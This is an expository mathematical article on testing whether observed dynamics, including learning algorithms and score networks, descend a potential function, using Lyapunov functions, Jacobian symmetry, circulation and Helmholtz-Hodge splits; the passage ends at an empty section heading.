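# Testing whether observed dynamics descend a hidden potential function

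## What it means to descend a potential

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time by some rule, such as a chemical mixture or a neural network in training. In some of these systems, a single function of the state, called a potential, accounts for all of the motion. The system moves downhill on this function the way honey slides down a tilted plate, so anyone who knows the function can work out where the system goes next from any starting point. In other systems, part of the motion runs in loops, and no potential can account for all of it because a system that always moves downhill can't return to where it started.

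Systems that descend a potential can be hard to tell from systems that don't, because both may settle down and get steadily better at some task. Physicists and economists have developed tests that distinguish them, and machine learning researchers now apply some of these tests to learning algorithms and to agents built on language models. The tests only make sense once "downhill" is defined, and people use the word for at least three different claims.

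### States, fields and slopes

The *state* of a system is the list of values its variables have at one moment. With two variables, $x$ and $y$, the state is a point in the plane. A *vector field* $F$ assigns each state an arrow giving the direction and speed of change there. The arrow's components are $\dot x$ and $\dot y$, the rates of change of $x$ and $y$. Following the arrows from a starting state traces out a trajectory.

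Now take a function $U$ that assigns one number to each state, and picture the number as a height. Its *gradient* $\nabla U$ is the list of its partial derivatives, $(\partial U/\partial x,\ \partial U/\partial y)$. Drawn as an arrow, the gradient points in the direction in which $U$ climbs fastest, and it is longer where the climb is steeper. If

$$F = -\nabla U$$

at every state, then $U$ is a *potential* for $F$, and $F$ is a *gradient field*. Many texts say "conservative" instead. That word has another use which is nearly the opposite: the university course note *Conservative and gradient systems* calls a system conservative when some quantity stays constant along its motion.

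*Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) starts with nearly the simplest case, a point between 0 and $\pi$ that moves at speed $\sin x$. Its potential is $\cos x$, which falls at the rate $\sin^2 x$ as the point moves from the maximum at 0 toward the minimum at $\pi$. On a line there is nothing to test, because every continuous field has a potential, the negative integral of the speed. With two variables, a single function has to produce both components of $F$, which is only sometimes possible. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* gives an example where it is, with the potential $x^2(x-1)^2 + y^2$. This potential has minima at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and a saddle point halfway between them, and the state moves toward the minimum on its side of the saddle.

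In these examples, the present state determines the whole future. In a noisy system, random kicks are added to the motion given by the arrows, so two runs from the same state diverge, and we track the probability distribution over states instead. This distribution often settles into one that the dynamics leave unchanged, called the *stationary distribution*, although the state in each run keeps changing.

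### The spiral

One small system is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Its field is

$$F(x,y) = (-x - wy,\ \ wx - y),$$

where $w$ is a fixed number. The terms $-x$ and $-y$ pull the state straight towards the origin, and the terms with $w$ push it sideways, at right angles to the pull. Let $r^2 = x^2 + y^2$ be the squared distance from the origin. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,r^2 = 2x(-x-wy) + 2y(wx-y) = -2r^2,$$

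since the two terms with $w$ cancel. So $r^2$ falls everywhere except at the origin itself, and $w$ has no influence on how fast. Meanwhile the direction of the point, as seen from the origin, turns at the constant rate $w$.

With $w = 0$ the state runs in along a straight ray, and $F$ is exactly the downhill slope of $r^2/2$. With any other $w$ it spirals in, and $F$ is not a gradient field. To see why, suppose that a potential existed and walk once round a circle about the origin, in the direction of the turning. At every step $F$ points partly along the walk, so the potential would have to drop at every step, and yet the walk ends at its starting point and therefore at its starting height. (The next section turns this argument into a measurement and adds a quicker check, the symmetry of a matrix of derivatives.)

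Two learners can produce the same spiral. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which each player adjusts its own parameters by gradient descent on its own loss, the quantity it is trying to reduce. Suppose one player controls $x$ and has the loss $x^2/2 + wxy$, while the other controls $y$ and has the loss $y^2/2 - wxy$. When both descend simultaneously, their joint motion is exactly $F$, which is not gradient descent on any single function unless $w = 0$. The paper also gives the extreme case, with losses $xy$ and $-xy$, in which nothing pulls the players inward and they circle the origin forever.

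### A function that never rises

The weakest claim is that some function, called a *Lyapunov function*, never increases along the motion. Lyapunov used such functions to prove that systems are stable. For the spiral, $r^2$ is one. Another is the energy of a mass on a spring with friction. *Math 341 Worksheet 24* (2014) shows that with position $y$, velocity $v$, stiffness $q$ and friction $p$, the energy $\tfrac12 v^2 + \tfrac12 q y^2$ changes at the rate $-pv^2$. The energy therefore never increases, but if the friction is weak, the mass still overshoots and swings back many times before it stops.

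One learns almost nothing about a system from the fact that it has a Lyapunov function. In 1978 the mathematician Charles Conley published a theorem showing that every continuous flow on a compact space has a *complete* Lyapunov function (a region of the plane is compact if it is bounded and includes its edge). This function is constant along trajectories within the set of *chain recurrent* states and strictly decreases along all others. A state is chain recurrent if one can return to it by following the dynamics and making occasional small jumps, however small the jumps have to be and however long the stretches between them.

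The proof, as Bernardi and colleagues sketch it, is a recipe for building the function. Take an attractor $A$, a region into which its surroundings drain, together with the set $A^*$ of states that never end up there. Form the ratio

$$\ell(x) = \frac{d(x,A)}{d(x,A) + d(x,A^*)},$$

where $d$ is distance; it is 0 on $A$ and 1 on $A^*$. Along a trajectory this ratio may rise for a while, so replace it by the highest value that it will reach from now on, which can only go down. Averaging that over the future, with weights that fade exponentially, makes the decrease strict. A system has at most countably many attractors, so one can add up the functions for all of them with shrinking weights, and the sum is Conley's function. At no point does the recipe ask what kind of system it is working on. Razvan, in *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, credits Hurley with versions for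 non-compact spaces, which include the whole plane, and Liu (2007), in *The random case of Conley's theorem*, proves a counterpart for random dynamical systems.

So every system the theorem covers will pass a test that only requires a Lyapunov function. If a system only circles, Conley's function is constant, so it never increases. The function can even be constant when the motion has a clear direction. Bernardi and colleagues describe a circle where the states on one arc stay still and all the others move in the same direction. Small jumps can carry a state across the motionless arc, so every state is chain recurrent and Conley's function is constant. A better Lyapunov function for this system falls wherever states move and rises back across the motionless arc.

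The claim becomes stronger if it requires a *strict* Lyapunov function, one that decreases at every state that is not a rest point. A single closed loop then refutes it. The spiral still satisfies the claim, since $r^2$ is strict. The energy of the spring is not strict, because it stops decreasing for an instant at each turning point, where $v = 0$. This is easy to fix. In *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, Bárta gives an example equivalent to the same spring with $p = q = 2$, where adding a small multiple of position times velocity to the energy is enough.

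### The slope, once distances may change

A stronger-sounding claim is that the motion follows the steepest slope of some function $V$, provided one measures distance suitably. Which way is steepest depends on which steps count as equally long. With ordinary distance, the steps of length one from a given state end on a circle. A *metric* $M$, a symmetric positive definite matrix that may vary from state to state, replaces the circle by an ellipse, and steepest descent becomes

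$$F = -M^{-1}\nabla V.$$

*Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes mainstream training, in an idealised continuous form, as a matrix times the downhill slope of a loss. The matrix is the identity for plain stochastic gradient descent and a diagonal matrix that adapts during training for Adam. This description is substantive because the algorithm's designer chose both the loss and the rule for the matrix before the run began.

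*Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, 2012) proves the claim in its title for states that are not at rest, provided the metric may be chosen after seeing the motion. Bárta gives the construction. At a moving state, every small displacement splits into a part along the contour of the Lyapunov function $V$ and a part along the motion. This split always works because $V$ strictly falls, so the motion never lies along the contour. The metric is then defined to make the two parts perpendicular and the squared length of the velocity equal to the rate at which $V$ falls. Under this metric the motion crosses the contours at right angles, which is what steepest descent means. Because the metric is built from the motion itself, no observation of moving states could have counted against it.

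Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, arrive at the same place for learning rules, with an explicit formula. Applied to the spiral with $V = r^2/2$ at the state $(1,0)$, the formula allows

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1+w^2 & w \\ w & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\,F = \begin{pmatrix} 1+w^2 & w \\ w & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ w \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = -\nabla V.$$

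Their result also covers learning rules that sometimes increase the loss, as long as the loss is always lower after a fixed period, because the average loss over that period then falls steadily. "All learning is gradient descent" is roughly true in this sense, but the sense is too broad to distinguish one learner from another.

The informative quantity is how far one has to bend the distances. Shoji and colleagues compute the smallest possible condition number of $M$ (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) as $(1+|\sin\psi|)/(1-|\sin\psi|)$, where $\psi$ is the angle between the motion and the ordinary downhill direction. For the spiral, $\tan\psi = w$, so this minimum is 1 at $w=0$, about 5.8 at $w=1$ and about 402 at $w=10$.

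Strict Lyapunov functions also exist for many systems. *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data* (2016) reviews theorems that guarantee a smooth one on the entire basin of any equilibrium that the system approaches exponentially fast. Together with the theorem of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, this implies that any such system is a gradient system in some metric on that basin, away from the equilibrium. The function is not unique, so the motion alone cannot identify it. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr, 2022) shows that one can choose in advance how fast a complete Lyapunov function decreases on any compact set outside the chain recurrent states.

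The claim can be false at rest points. As the spiral's state approaches the origin along the $x$-axis, the matrix above stays the same. Rotating it to fit the $y$-axis gives a matrix with $1$ and $1+w^2$ on the diagonal and $-w$ off it, so the two matrices disagree at the origin. Bárta proves that if the field's linear part at a rest point is invertible and has an eigenvalue that is not real, then no metric works on any neighbourhood of that point, for any twice continuously differentiable Lyapunov function. The spiral's eigenvalues are $-1 \pm iw$, so choosing a different metric doesn't help.

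Something similar happens in a noisy system that jumps at random among finitely many states at fixed rates. Let $\mu$ be its current distribution and $\pi$ its stationary one. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, recall that the relative entropy $\sum \mu \log(\mu/\pi)$, which measures how far $\mu$ is from $\pi$, falls whatever the rates are. This holds even for three states with jumps only from A to B, B to C and C to A, where the circulation never stops. But they also report that this fall is steepest descent in some metric on the distributions only if the system satisfies detailed balance, meaning that in the stationary state every jump is as frequent as its reverse. By their general conditions, the obstacle to steepest descent is again at the rest point, which here is the stationary distribution.

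### The exact slope

The strictest claim is that the equation from the beginning, $F = -\nabla U$, holds with ordinary distance in the given coordinates. The linear part of such a field at any equilibrium has only real eigenvalues, which *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (2019) lists among the standard properties of gradient systems. Its trajectories therefore cannot spiral into an equilibrium, whereas those of $F$ do.

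Whether a field is a gradient field depends on the units. The potential $\tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 y^2 + \tfrac12 xy$ has the downhill slope $(-x - \tfrac12 y,\ -y - \tfrac12 x)$, in which each variable affects the other equally. If we record $Y = 2y$ instead of $y$, the same motion becomes $(-x - \tfrac14 Y,\ -Y - x)$. The cross-effects are now unequal, so the field is no longer a gradient field in these units. From here on, the coordinates and the ordinary distance between states stay fixed unless stated otherwise, and "gradient field" means a field that exactly equals the downhill slope of a potential in those coordinates.

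### One slope, one objective?

Engineers train a learner by writing down a loss and moving the parameters down its slope. We could try to reverse this process by observing an agent, finding the function that its behaviour descends, and calling that function its objective. If the behaviour does descend one function, does that justify saying that the system has one objective?

The two players from the spiral show why this is hard to answer. At $w=0$ their losses are $x^2/2$ and $y^2/2$, neither player affects the other, and their joint motion is exactly gradient descent on $(x^2+y^2)/2$. It is unclear whether that counts as one objective or two. At any other $w$ the joint motion is not gradient descent on any function, yet $r^2$ still falls throughout, though neither player has it as a loss. Systems without a potential can still improve. *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025)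 analyses networks whose learning rule is not gradient descent on any objective, and some of them reduce their error faster than gradient descent does.

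## Symmetric Jacobians and zero circulation

Adding up the component of the spiral field along a circle showed that it has no potential. The same test works for any field and any closed path. If the total is not zero, no potential exists. A second test checks whether the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, is symmetric at each state, meaning that any two variables affect each other's rates of change equally. On a region without holes, the two tests are equivalent, and a field is a gradient field if the total is zero around every closed path or the Jacobian is symmetric at every state.

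### Why the two tests agree

Let $F$ have components $F_1,\dots,F_n$ with continuous derivatives. Its *Jacobian* $J$ is the matrix with entries $J_{ij}=\partial F_i/\partial x_j$. It is symmetric if $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$ for every pair, so that a small increase in $x_j$ changes the speed of $x_i$ exactly as much as the same increase in $x_i$ changes the speed of $x_j$. The *circulation* of $F$ round a closed path $c(t)$, which leaves a state at $t=0$ and returns to it at $t=1$, is

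$$\oint F\cdot dc=\int_0^1 F(c(t))\cdot c'(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose that $F=-\nabla U$. By the chain rule, the height $U(c(t))$ changes at the rate $\nabla U\cdot c'=-F\cdot c'$. The circulation is therefore the height at the start minus the height at the end, which is zero on a closed path.

Conversely, suppose that the circulation is zero around every closed path. Pick a state $a$, and let $U(x)$ be minus the integral of $F$ along a path from $a$ to $x$. Every path gives the same value, because going out along one and back along another makes a closed path, which has zero circulation. Lengthening the path by a short step $h$ in the direction of $x_i$ changes $U$ by roughly $-hF_i(x)$. Dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero gives $\partial U/\partial x_i=-F_i$. This holds for every $i$, so $F$ is a gradient field.

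A gradient field also has a symmetric Jacobian, because $J_{ij}=-\partial^2U/\partial x_j\partial x_i$ and the order of differentiation makes no difference.

The remaining step leads from a symmetric Jacobian to a potential. It is known as *Poincaré's lemma*, and it is the only step that can fail when the region has holes. Thornton, Béthune and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, state it for *star-shaped* regions, in which straight lines from some central state reach every other state without leaving the region. Put the origin at the centre and define

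$$U(x)=-\int_0^1 x\cdot F(tx)\,dt.$$

To find the slope of $U$, differentiate the integrand with respect to $x_i$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_j x_jF_j(tx)=F_i(tx)+t\sum_j x_jJ_{ji}(tx)=F_i(tx)+t\sum_j J_{ij}(tx)\,x_j=\frac{d}{dt}\big[t\,F_i(tx)\big].$$

Only the second equality uses symmetry, to replace $J_{ji}$ with $J_{ij}$. Integrating the last expression from 0 to 1 gives $F_i(x)$, so $\partial U/\partial x_i=-F_i$, as required.

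The whole of $n$-dimensional space is star-shaped, so *Gradient Networks* (Chaudhari, Pranav and Moura, 2025) uses the lemma without mentioning regions: a differentiable field on the whole space has a potential if and only if its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere. On other regions, a symmetric Jacobian still guarantees a potential if every closed path can shrink to a point without leaving the region. The shrinking path sweeps out a surface, which we can cut into cells small enough that each fits inside a ball. A ball is star-shaped, so the circulation round each cell is zero. When we add up these circulations, the contributions from shared edges cancel, because neighbouring cells run along them in opposite directions. The sum is therefore the circulation round the original path, which must also be zero.

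For the spiral, $F=(-x-wy,\ wx-y)$, the Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-w\\ w&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The curl, which in the plane is $\partial F_2/\partial x-\partial F_1/\partial y$, is $2w$. At the point $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ on the unit circle, the anticlockwise unit tangent is $(-\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$, and the component of $F$ along it is $w$ for every $\theta$. The circle has length $2\pi$, so the anticlockwise circulation around it is $2\pi w$. This matches the curl, since curl is circulation per unit area and the circle encloses an area of $\pi$.

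### Recovering the potential

The formula in Poincaré's lemma can also be used to compute the potential. For the field $(-x-\tfrac12y,\ -y-\tfrac12x)$ from the discussion of units above, the integrand along the straight line from the origin to $(x,y)$ is $-t(x^2+xy+y^2)$. Integrating over $t$ from 0 to 1 and changing the sign recovers the potential $\tfrac12(x^2+xy+y^2)$.

The recipe also produces an answer for fields that have no potential. Integrating the spiral along a straight line gives $r^2/2$ for every value of $w$. Integrating along the $x$-axis and then parallel to the $y$-axis gives $r^2/2-wxy$, while taking the $y$-direction first gives $r^2/2+wxy$. The last two answers differ by $2wxy$, which is the curl times the area of the rectangle between the two routes. A single integration therefore can't show whether a potential exists, so we have to compare integrals along at least two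 routes.

Lorraine and Hossain (2019), in *JacNet*, propose learning a function by training a neural network to output its derivative and then integrating that output. They point out that with several input variables, the output need not be a gradient field, in which case the value of the learned function depends on the path of integration. This problem could not arise in their experiments, which had only one input variable.

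Integrating an imperfect field to recover differences in potential can still work well over short distances. A *diffusion model* generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step it uses a network that estimates the *score*, the gradient of $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability density of images with that much noise in them. The score points uphill on $\log p$, so the potential is $-\log p$. *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* (Lam, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) accepts or rejects each proposed step according to how much more probable the new image is than the old. The network does not output probabilities, so the method integrates the score along the straight line between the two images, using its values at both ends and at the midpoint. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this kept a common error measure for generated images at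 1.99 when the steps were made eight times larger. Without the accept-or-reject rule, the error rose from 1.97 to 27.03. This is good evidence that the integral is accurate enough over one short step, but it doesn't show whether the integral stays accurate around long loops, where small errors can add up.

### A hole in the region

Now consider the field

$$G(x,y)=\frac{(-y,\ x)}{r^2},$$

defined everywhere except at the origin. Both $\partial G_2/\partial x$ and $\partial G_1/\partial y$ equal $(y^2-x^2)/r^4$, so the Jacobian is symmetric and the curl is zero wherever $G$ exists. But on a circle of radius $R$ about the origin, $G$ points along the circle with length $1/R$, and the circle has length $2\pi R$. The circulation is $2\pi$ for every such circle, and a state that follows $G$ goes round the origin forever.

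Poincaré's lemma doesn't apply because a closed path around the missing origin can't shrink to a point. $G$ does have a potential, minus the polar angle, in any region where no path can circle the origin, such as the plane cut along a ray from the origin. Without the cut, the angle increases by $2\pi$ on every lap, so it doesn't have a single value at each state. In three dimensions, removing a single point causes no such problem, because a path can slide past it, but removing a whole line does.

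Missing data can mislead as much as a hole in the region. If we replace the denominator $r^2$ by $r^2+0.01$, the field exists everywhere. Its curl is 200 at the origin but only about 0.02 on the unit circle, and less further out. If the system never comes near the origin, an observer would measure nearly symmetric Jacobians at every state it visits, although the circulation round the unit circle is still 6.2. The Jacobian test depends on how well the data cover the states inside the loop, so it is worth integrating round a few long loops as well.

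### Splitting a field into slope and remainder

If a field fails the tests, it is natural to ask how much of it is a gradient. The *Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition* writes

$$F=-\nabla U+R,\qquad \nabla\cdot R=0,$$

where the second condition means that the remainder $R$ has no sources or sinks: as much flows into any small volume as flows out. Taking the divergence of both sides gives $\nabla^2U=-\nabla\cdot F$, an equation that one can solve for $U$. For the spiral, an obvious solution is $U=r^2/2$, which leaves the pure rotation $R=w(-y,x)$.

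We can get other solutions by adding to $U$ any function $h$ with $\nabla^2h=0$ and adding $\nabla h$ to $R$ to compensate. With $h=wxy$, the spiral splits into a potential $r^2/2+wxy$ and a remainder $(0,\ 2wx)$, which moves states straight up or down instead of around the origin, faster the further they are from the $y$-axis. If $w$ is greater than 1, this potential has a saddle at the origin, where $r^2/2$ has its minimum. Both splits satisfy the definition, so anyone who wants to infer the system's goal from $U$ needs a reason to prefer one of them.

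The usual way to choose $R$ is to require that it run along the edge of the region and never cross it. On a disc about the origin, the rotation satisfies this boundary condition but the sliding flow doesn't. The condition also makes $-\nabla U$ the gradient field closest to $F$ in mean squared distance over the disc. On a square, the rotation would cross the sides, so the same condition gives a different potential for the same field.

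A weighting can replace the boundary. Thornton and colleagues train a second network to output a single number whose gradient is as close as possible to the output of an existing score network, on average over the density $p$ of noisy images. The remainder $R$ then satisfies $\nabla\cdot(pR)=0$, so moving all the states along $R$ leaves $p$ unchanged. If $p$ is a round bell curve, this gives the spiral the potential $r^2/2$ again. If the bell curve instead has three times as much variance in $x$ as in $y$, the best potential is $r^2/2-\tfrac12wxy$, which has a saddle at the origin once $w$ exceeds 2. The potential therefore depends on where the states lie as well as on the rule that moves them.

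The conditions $\nabla\cdot R=0$ and $\nabla\cdot(pR)=0$ are easy to confuse. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) splits a learned score into $\nabla\Phi+R$ with $\nabla\cdot R=0$, and states that the squared error of the score is the squared error of $\nabla\Phi$ plus the squared size of $R$, so that training reduces each separately. But when the error is averaged over $p$, the cross term between $R$ and the error in $\nabla\Phi$ is guaranteed to vanish only if $\nabla\cdot(pR)=0$.

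All these splits leave the same curl in $R$, because a gradient has no curl. The asymmetry of the Jacobian is therefore safer to measure than the size of the remainder.

### Testing with random vectors

In high dimensions the full Jacobian is expensive. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the Jacobian of a network that maps images to images has over nine million entries, and computing it takes 3,072 passes through the network. Fortunately, one can estimate its asymmetry without ever writing it down. Draw two independent vectors $u$ and $v$ whose entries are standard normal random numbers. Then

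$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot Jv-v\cdot Ju)^2\big]=\|J-J^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2,$$

where the right-hand side, the squared *Frobenius norm*, is the sum of the squares of all entries.

Since $v\cdot Ju=u\cdot J^{\mathsf T}v$, the bracket equals $u\cdot Av=\sum_{ij}u_iA_{ij}v_j$, where $A=J-J^{\mathsf T}$. When we square this sum, products of two different terms average to zero because the entries of $u$ and $v$ are independent with mean zero. Each squared term averages to $A_{ij}^2$ because the entries have variance 1. For the spiral, the non-zero entries of $A$ are $2w$ and $-2w$, so the average of the squared sum is $8w^2$.

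The quantity in the bracket also measures circulation. The line integral of the field around a tiny parallelogram with sides $\epsilon u$ and $\epsilon v$ is $\epsilon^2(u\cdot Jv-v\cdot Ju)$, up to sign and smaller terms. So each pair of random vectors gives the circulation around a small loop in a random orientation.

The test doesn't require access to the inside of the system. For a small $\epsilon$,

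$$Jv\approx\frac{F(x+\epsilon v)-F(x-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon},$$

so four evaluations of the field are enough for one pair. An observer who can't query the field has to estimate it from trajectories first.

The estimate is noisy. With $N$ pairs, its relative error is at least $\sqrt{2/N}$, so an accuracy of 10% takes at least 200 pairs. If the field is a neural network, a better version is to average $\|v^{\mathsf T}J-Jv\|^2$ over single random vectors $v$, as Thornton and colleagues do. This quantity has the same mean, and it needs far fewer draws when the asymmetry is spread over many directions. Automatic differentiation, which deep-learning software uses to compute gradients, gives both products in a few passes through the network.

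### How asymmetric trained networks are

The raw norm depends on the scale of the field, so it has to be compared with something. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, divide it by the size of the Jacobian:

$$\alpha=\frac{\|J-J^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2}{4\,\|J\|_F^2}.$$

Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $(J+J^{\mathsf T})/2$ and an antisymmetric part $(J-J^{\mathsf T})/2$, and their squared norms add up to that of $J$. So $\alpha$ is the share of the antisymmetric part. It is 0 if the Jacobian is symmetric and 1 if it is purely antisymmetric. For the spiral it is $w^2/(1+w^2)$, or one half at $w=1$. (Thornton and colleagues leave out the factor 4, which makes their scores four times as large.)

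Score networks are a good place to try this out, because the right answer is known. The exact score is a gradient by definition, so any asymmetry in a trained network is an error. Chao and colleagues compared three ways of building the network. An ordinary score network outputs the field directly, and nothing forces the output to be a gradient. An energy-based network computes a single number and then differentiates it, so its Jacobian is a matrix of second derivatives and has to be symmetric. The third is an ordinary network with a penalty on asymmetry during training, estimated with random vectors. Their average values of $\alpha$ were:

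| Training data | Ordinary network | With penalty | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gaussians (2 variables) | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0 |
| Checkerboard (2 variables) | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Spirals (2 variables) | 8.2% | 5.7% | 0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.065% | 0.048% | 0 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 pixels | 0.072% | 0.055% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.19% | 0.084% | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23% | 0.14% | 0 |

A network can pass this test perfectly and still produce worse images. With one common sampling method on CIFAR-10, the energy-based network had an image error of 16.7, against 7.5 for the ordinary network and 7.2 for the one with the penalty. The energy-based network's output is always the gradient of some function, but that function matched the data less well. Thornton and colleagues found energy-based networks unstable to train directly, so they fit theirs to an existing score network.

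A network can also have a symmetric Jacobian without computing a single number. Chaudhari and colleagues build gradient fields of the form $W^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx+a)+b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $\sigma$ applies a fixed curve to each entry. The Jacobian is $W^{\mathsf T}DW$ with a diagonal matrix $D$, which is symmetric because the same weights appear on both sides. Chaudhari and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that an arbitrary network would be a gradient field, but training can bring a network close to one. Chao and colleagues trained a network of this shape with separate weights on the two sides and penalised asymmetry. The asymmetry nearly disappeared, although the two sets of weights remained different.

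Other measurements on score networks gave similar results. In *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories*, Tan, Aarts and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to generate configurations of a physical field on a grid. An untrained network had an asymmetric share of one half. On a 128×128 grid, the share fell during training and stayed well below one half at all three noise levels plotted. Lam and colleagues measured a CIFAR-10 network at six noise levels and found a share of at most 0.66%. Thornton and colleagues report that their networks were close to gradient fields except when almost no noise was left, where the exact score changes very sharply from one image to the next.

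### What counts as symmetric enough

The Jacobian $J$ of an estimated field is never exactly symmetric unless the field's construction forces it to be, so the test needs a threshold above zero for the antisymmetric share. One candidate is one half, the value for an untrained network. If the entries of $J$ are independent random numbers, the symmetric and antisymmetric parts have nearly equal shares in high dimensions (with two variables, the antisymmetric share is only a quarter). A share well below one half shows only that the field is closer to a gradient than a random one would be.

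Even a very small antisymmetric share can have a trivial explanation. When the noise in an image has a large standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact score is close to $-x/\sigma^2$, whatever the images show. Its Jacobian is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which is symmetric. This is probably why Lam and colleagues measured a share of 0.0000017% at their highest noise level. As an example, suppose a matrix is the sum of the identity and a matrix of independent random entries whose squares sum to 1% of those of the identity. Its antisymmetric share is only about 0.5%, although the share for the random matrix alone is about one half. One remedy is to subtract the average diagonal entry from each diagonal entry before computing $\|J\|_F^2$. This leaves the numerator unchanged and raises the share in the example to about one half.

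Because $\alpha$ is a ratio of squares, small values also look more reassuring than they should. A spiral with $\alpha=0.66\%$ has $w\approx0.08$. Its state turns by less than 5 degrees while getting about 2.7 times closer to the origin, so the potential $r^2/2$ predicts the path well. But the circulation around the unit circle is 0.51, slightly more than the height difference of 0.5 between the circle and the origin. Whether 0.66% is negligible therefore depends on whether the potential is used to predict where the state goes next or to assign consistent heights to distant states.

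In high dimensions, averaging can hide strong circulation in a few directions. Suppose that each of 3,072 variables decays towards zero at the same rate, except that two of them also rotate round each other with $w=1$. Those two follow a spiral that no potential could produce, yet $\alpha$ is only 0.065%, the same as for the best ordinary network in the table. One can find such a plane from the largest singular value of $J-J^{\mathsf T}$, which is the greatest factor by which this matrix stretches any vector. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix gives this value without computing the full Jacobian. This test would still miss the field with the smoothed-out hole, which scores 0.01% on the unit circle while its state keeps circling. Detecting that field's circulation requires measuring it around a long loop.

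The score $\alpha$ also depends on the units. For the field $(-x-\tfrac12y,\ -y-\tfrac12x)$, doubling the scale of $y$ raises $\alpha$ from 0 to 9%, more than any network in the table. This hardly matters for images, since every variable is the brightness of a pixel. For a system that mixes quantities of different kinds, such as prices and amounts of goods, $\alpha$ means little until someone has justified the scales. It also means little for a field whose direction is known but whose speed is not, since multiplying a gradient field by a positive function usually makes the Jacobian asymmetric.

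All this is a reason to calibrate the threshold to each problem rather than use a universal one. To do so, one can simulate data from a known gradient field with a similar number of variables and amount of noise, estimate the field by the same method as for the real data, and compute $\alpha$. Repeating this many times shows how much asymmetry estimation error produces by itself, and only a score well above that range counts against a potential. The measurements by Chao and colleagues provide such a calibration for their own networks, since the true field was a gradient in every case. Error alone produced up to 0.23% on images and 8% on the two-variable spirals data. A score of 5% from a similar network, fitted to a similarly difficult two-variable system, would therefore be no reason to reject a potential.

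## Learning algorithms that are not gradient descent on anything

Many learning algorithms have an update rule given by a formula that can be differentiated, so unequal cross-derivatives at a single state are enough to rule out a potential. A slightly asymmetric Jacobian proves little when the field is only an estimate. The state here consists of the numbers that the algorithm adjusts and anything else that it stores between steps. The field is the expected update, averaged over the random data used in a step. This average removes the noise of stochastic gradient descent, though that noise matters for entropy production. Some of the algorithms below climb a reward instead of descending a loss, which flips the sign of the potential but doesn't affect the test.

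### Momentum on a single loss

Gradient descent with momentum adds past slopes to a velocity $v$ and moves the parameter $x$ with that velocity. In continuous time, with loss $f$ and friction $\mu$,

$$\dot x=v,\qquad \dot v=-f'(x)-\mu v.$$

The state is the pair $(x,v)$. The cross-derivatives are $\partial\dot x/\partial v=1$ and $\partial\dot v/\partial x=-f''(x)$, which have opposite signs wherever the loss curves upwards. Measuring the velocity in other units can't make them equal there, because it multiplies one by a positive number and divides the other by the same number.

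With $f=qx^2/2$, this is the spring with friction from earlier. If $\mu<2\sqrt q$, the parameter overshoots the minimum and the eigenvalues there are complex, so by Bárta's theorem the motion near the minimum is not steepest descent in any metric. With more friction, the eigenvalues are real and a suitable metric exists. The designer specified one loss in both cases. The test fails because the state includes a velocity as well as the parameter being optimised.

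### Two learners and potential games

Now let one learner adjust $x$ to reduce its loss $\ell_1(x,y)$, while another adjusts $y$ to reduce $\ell_2(x,y)$. Their joint update and its cross-derivatives are

$$F=\left(-\frac{\partial\ell_1}{\partial x},\ -\frac{\partial\ell_2}{\partial y}\right),\qquad \frac{\partial F_1}{\partial y}=-\frac{\partial^2\ell_1}{\partial x\partial y},\qquad \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial x}=-\frac{\partial^2\ell_2}{\partial x\partial y}.$$

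The learners from earlier that circle the origin forever have losses $xy$ and $-xy$. Their update is $(-y,x)$, whose cross-derivatives are $-1$ and $1$, so the Jacobian is antisymmetric. In practice, the learners take steps of finite size $h$, each of which multiplies their squared distance from the origin by $1+h^2$, so they slowly spiral outwards instead of circling.

The joint update is a gradient exactly when the two mixed derivatives agree everywhere, which means that $\ell_1-\ell_2$ is a function of $x$ plus a function of $y$. Economists call such a game an *exact potential game*. It has a single function $U$ that changes by exactly as much as a player's loss when only that player changes its variable.

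Descending $U$ can raise every player's loss. For example, two players who control $x$ and $y$ could have the losses $\tfrac12(x-1)^2+2y$ and $\tfrac12(y-1)^2+2x$, so that increasing either player's variable raises the other's loss. Both mixed derivatives are zero, and the joint update is gradient descent on $U=\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\tfrac12(y-1)^2$. Starting from $(0,0)$, the players move straight to $(1,1)$, and both of their losses rise from 0.5 to 2.

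### Temporal-difference learning

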